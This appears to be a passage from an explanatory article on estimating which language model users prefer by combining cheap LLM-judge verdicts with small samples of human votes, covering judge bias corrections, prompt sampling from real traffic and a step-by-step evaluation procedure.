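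Maia Polo and colleagues also found that all six judges gave less credit for length and creativity than Arena's voters did, and more for bold text. This contradicts the usual finding that judges overrate long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found a strong preference for long answers among cheap judges but none among leading models. A standard length correction could therefore make some judges less like people. The same paper shows that a judge's verdicts alone can't reveal whether it prefers an answer for its quality or its presentation. This can be tested for a particular judge and task with a few trusted human labels.

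Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, learn a correction to the cheap score from one model's answers and check whether it holds for others. They gave 4,961 Arena prompts to five configurations, including two Llama models of different sizes and one configuration designed to give unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano graded every answer, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the reference grades.

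With reference grades for only 5% of the prompts, Landesberg and Narayan's method correctly ordered 99% of configuration pairs at one-fourteenth of the full cost. This is consistent with the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved, because they assume that each model needs its own estimate of the judge's bias, while Landesberg and Narayan save money by using one correction for all five configurations.

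Across all settings, the correction raised the share of pairs ordered correctly only slightly, from 91% to 94%. It made a much larger difference to the scores. The 95% confidence intervals from the raw grades never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time. The experiment used no human judgements, so it shows only that a cheap model can substitute for an expensive one, which is probably easier than predicting people's votes.

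To check the correction on a new model, Landesberg and Narayan collect 50 to 200 reference labels for its answers and test whether the average difference between labels and predictions is zero. The unhelpful configuration failed this test because its corrected scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was still correctly ranked last.

A check this small can miss errors that matter. With yes-or-no votes and a correlation of 0.6, the margin of error on the average difference is about 11 percentage points for 50 votes, 8 for 100 and 6 for 200. A judge that favoured the new model by 5 points would often pass, even though that bias would make an even contest look like a 55% win.

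Another approach, used in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), treats the judge like a medical test with known error rates. Suppose the judge picks the new model on 85% of the prompts where people prefer it and on 25% of the rest. If it picks the new model on 59% of all prompts, then people prefer that model on (0.59 − 0.25)/(0.85 − 0.25), or about 57%. In a comparison by Landesberg and Narayan, a simple version of this correction had confidence intervals nine times as wide as their own method's, but it was much less biased when the share of wins in the labelled sample differed from that in the data it was applied to.

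### Sampling prompts from one's own users

Votes on public prompts may be a poor guide for a team whose users ask for different things. Boyeau and colleagues warn that the guarantees of prediction-powered inference can fail if the labelled prompts don't represent those the model will receive in use. The best source of prompts to label is therefore a random sample of the team's own traffic.

Developers have begun to publish tests of this kind. In OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have a new model write another. They measure how often the new replies show unwanted behaviour, then repeat the measurement on real traffic after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports the results for GPT-5.4. For kinds of behaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation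 predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of challenging prompts.

The study measured unwanted behaviour, not preferences, but a team could collect votes on the same kind of replies. The result also shows why a team may need two sets of prompts. Difficult prompts like Arena-Hard's help rank models, but they can be poor for predicting how models behave in ordinary use.

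Users may not expect strangers to read their conversations, so a team needs permission before showing the conversations to raters. It should also replace identifying details with invented ones, such as made-up names and addresses in a letter to a landlord, because blanks can change how a model answers. Users who give permission may differ from those who refuse, so the team should compare the topics the two groups discuss if its privacy rules allow. OpenAI replays anonymized conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. OpenAI has also examined whether outsiders without such data can use a representative sample of WildChat's public conversations instead.

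A random sample of requests gives heavy users more influence than a random sample of users does. It is the right sample for estimating how the average request will turn out, but estimating how the average person will fare requires sampling users. Near-duplicate requests should stay in either sample, because removing them would make common requests look rare.

Rare but important requests may hardly appear in a random sample, so it makes sense to add more of them to the test and reduce their weight when calculating the win rate. Suppose difficult requests make up 5% of traffic but half of the test, and the new model wins 70% of them and 52% of the rest. The unweighted win rate is 61%, but the expected win rate in use is 0.95 × 52 + 0.05 × 70, or about 53%. The team should still report the 70% separately, because a failure on a difficult request may do more harm than one on an easy request.

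Keeping some prompts fixed makes model versions easier to compare, and adding new ones each month shows whether users' requests have changed. Neither group should enter the training data.

Spreading votes across many prompts is more useful than collecting many votes on a few. In their Arena data, Fradkin and colleagues found that differences between models' averages explained only 9% of the variation in the accuracy of individual answers. Even the same model's answers to the same prompt varied considerably in how much users would like them. With only a handful of prompts, the weaker model could therefore easily look better.

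### A procedure

1. **Set the smallest difference that matters.** If a 52% win rate wouldn't justify switching models, there is no need to pay for enough votes to detect it.
2. **Make a shortlist with a cheap test.** If the test's estimate of the gap between two models is typically off by 25 Arena points, keep every model within about 50 points of the leader.
3. **Judge a large sample.** Draw about 5,000 prompts from real traffic, generate answers from the current model and the candidate, and have a judge from a different model family compare them. At the prices Lushtaku and colleagues found in 2026, 5,000 verdicts cost between about $1 and $21, or twice that for judging in both orders.
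4. **Collect votes on a random part of it.** Ask users, or people like them, to compare about 200 of the pairs without seeing the models' names. Use the votes to calculate ρ and the corrected win rate.
5. **Decide, or collect more votes.** If the confidence interval still includes both a useful improvement and no improvement, more votes are needed. Set the maximum number in advance, because checking after every few votes and stopping at the first apparent win produces too many false wins. If the maximum isn't enough, choose by price or speed.
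6. **Check the correction on later versions.** Judge each version against the same older model, which also helps to separate real progress from rising standards among voters. Use the existing correction only while none of the conditions below applies.

The team should collect at least 100 new votes before relying on the judge again if:

- the judge, its instructions or the mix of users' requests has changed;
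- the new version comes from a different model family, or its answers differ noticeably in length or format;
- developers used the judge's scores to train the new version or to select it;
- three months have passed since the last votes (the exact period matters less than having one).

If the new votes differ from the corrected verdicts on average by more than the margin of error, the team should discard the old correction and return to step 4. Otherwise, it can keep the correction for differences between versions that are larger than that margin, which is about 8 percentage points with 100 votes. If a smaller difference would affect the decision, the team needs new votes on those two versions.
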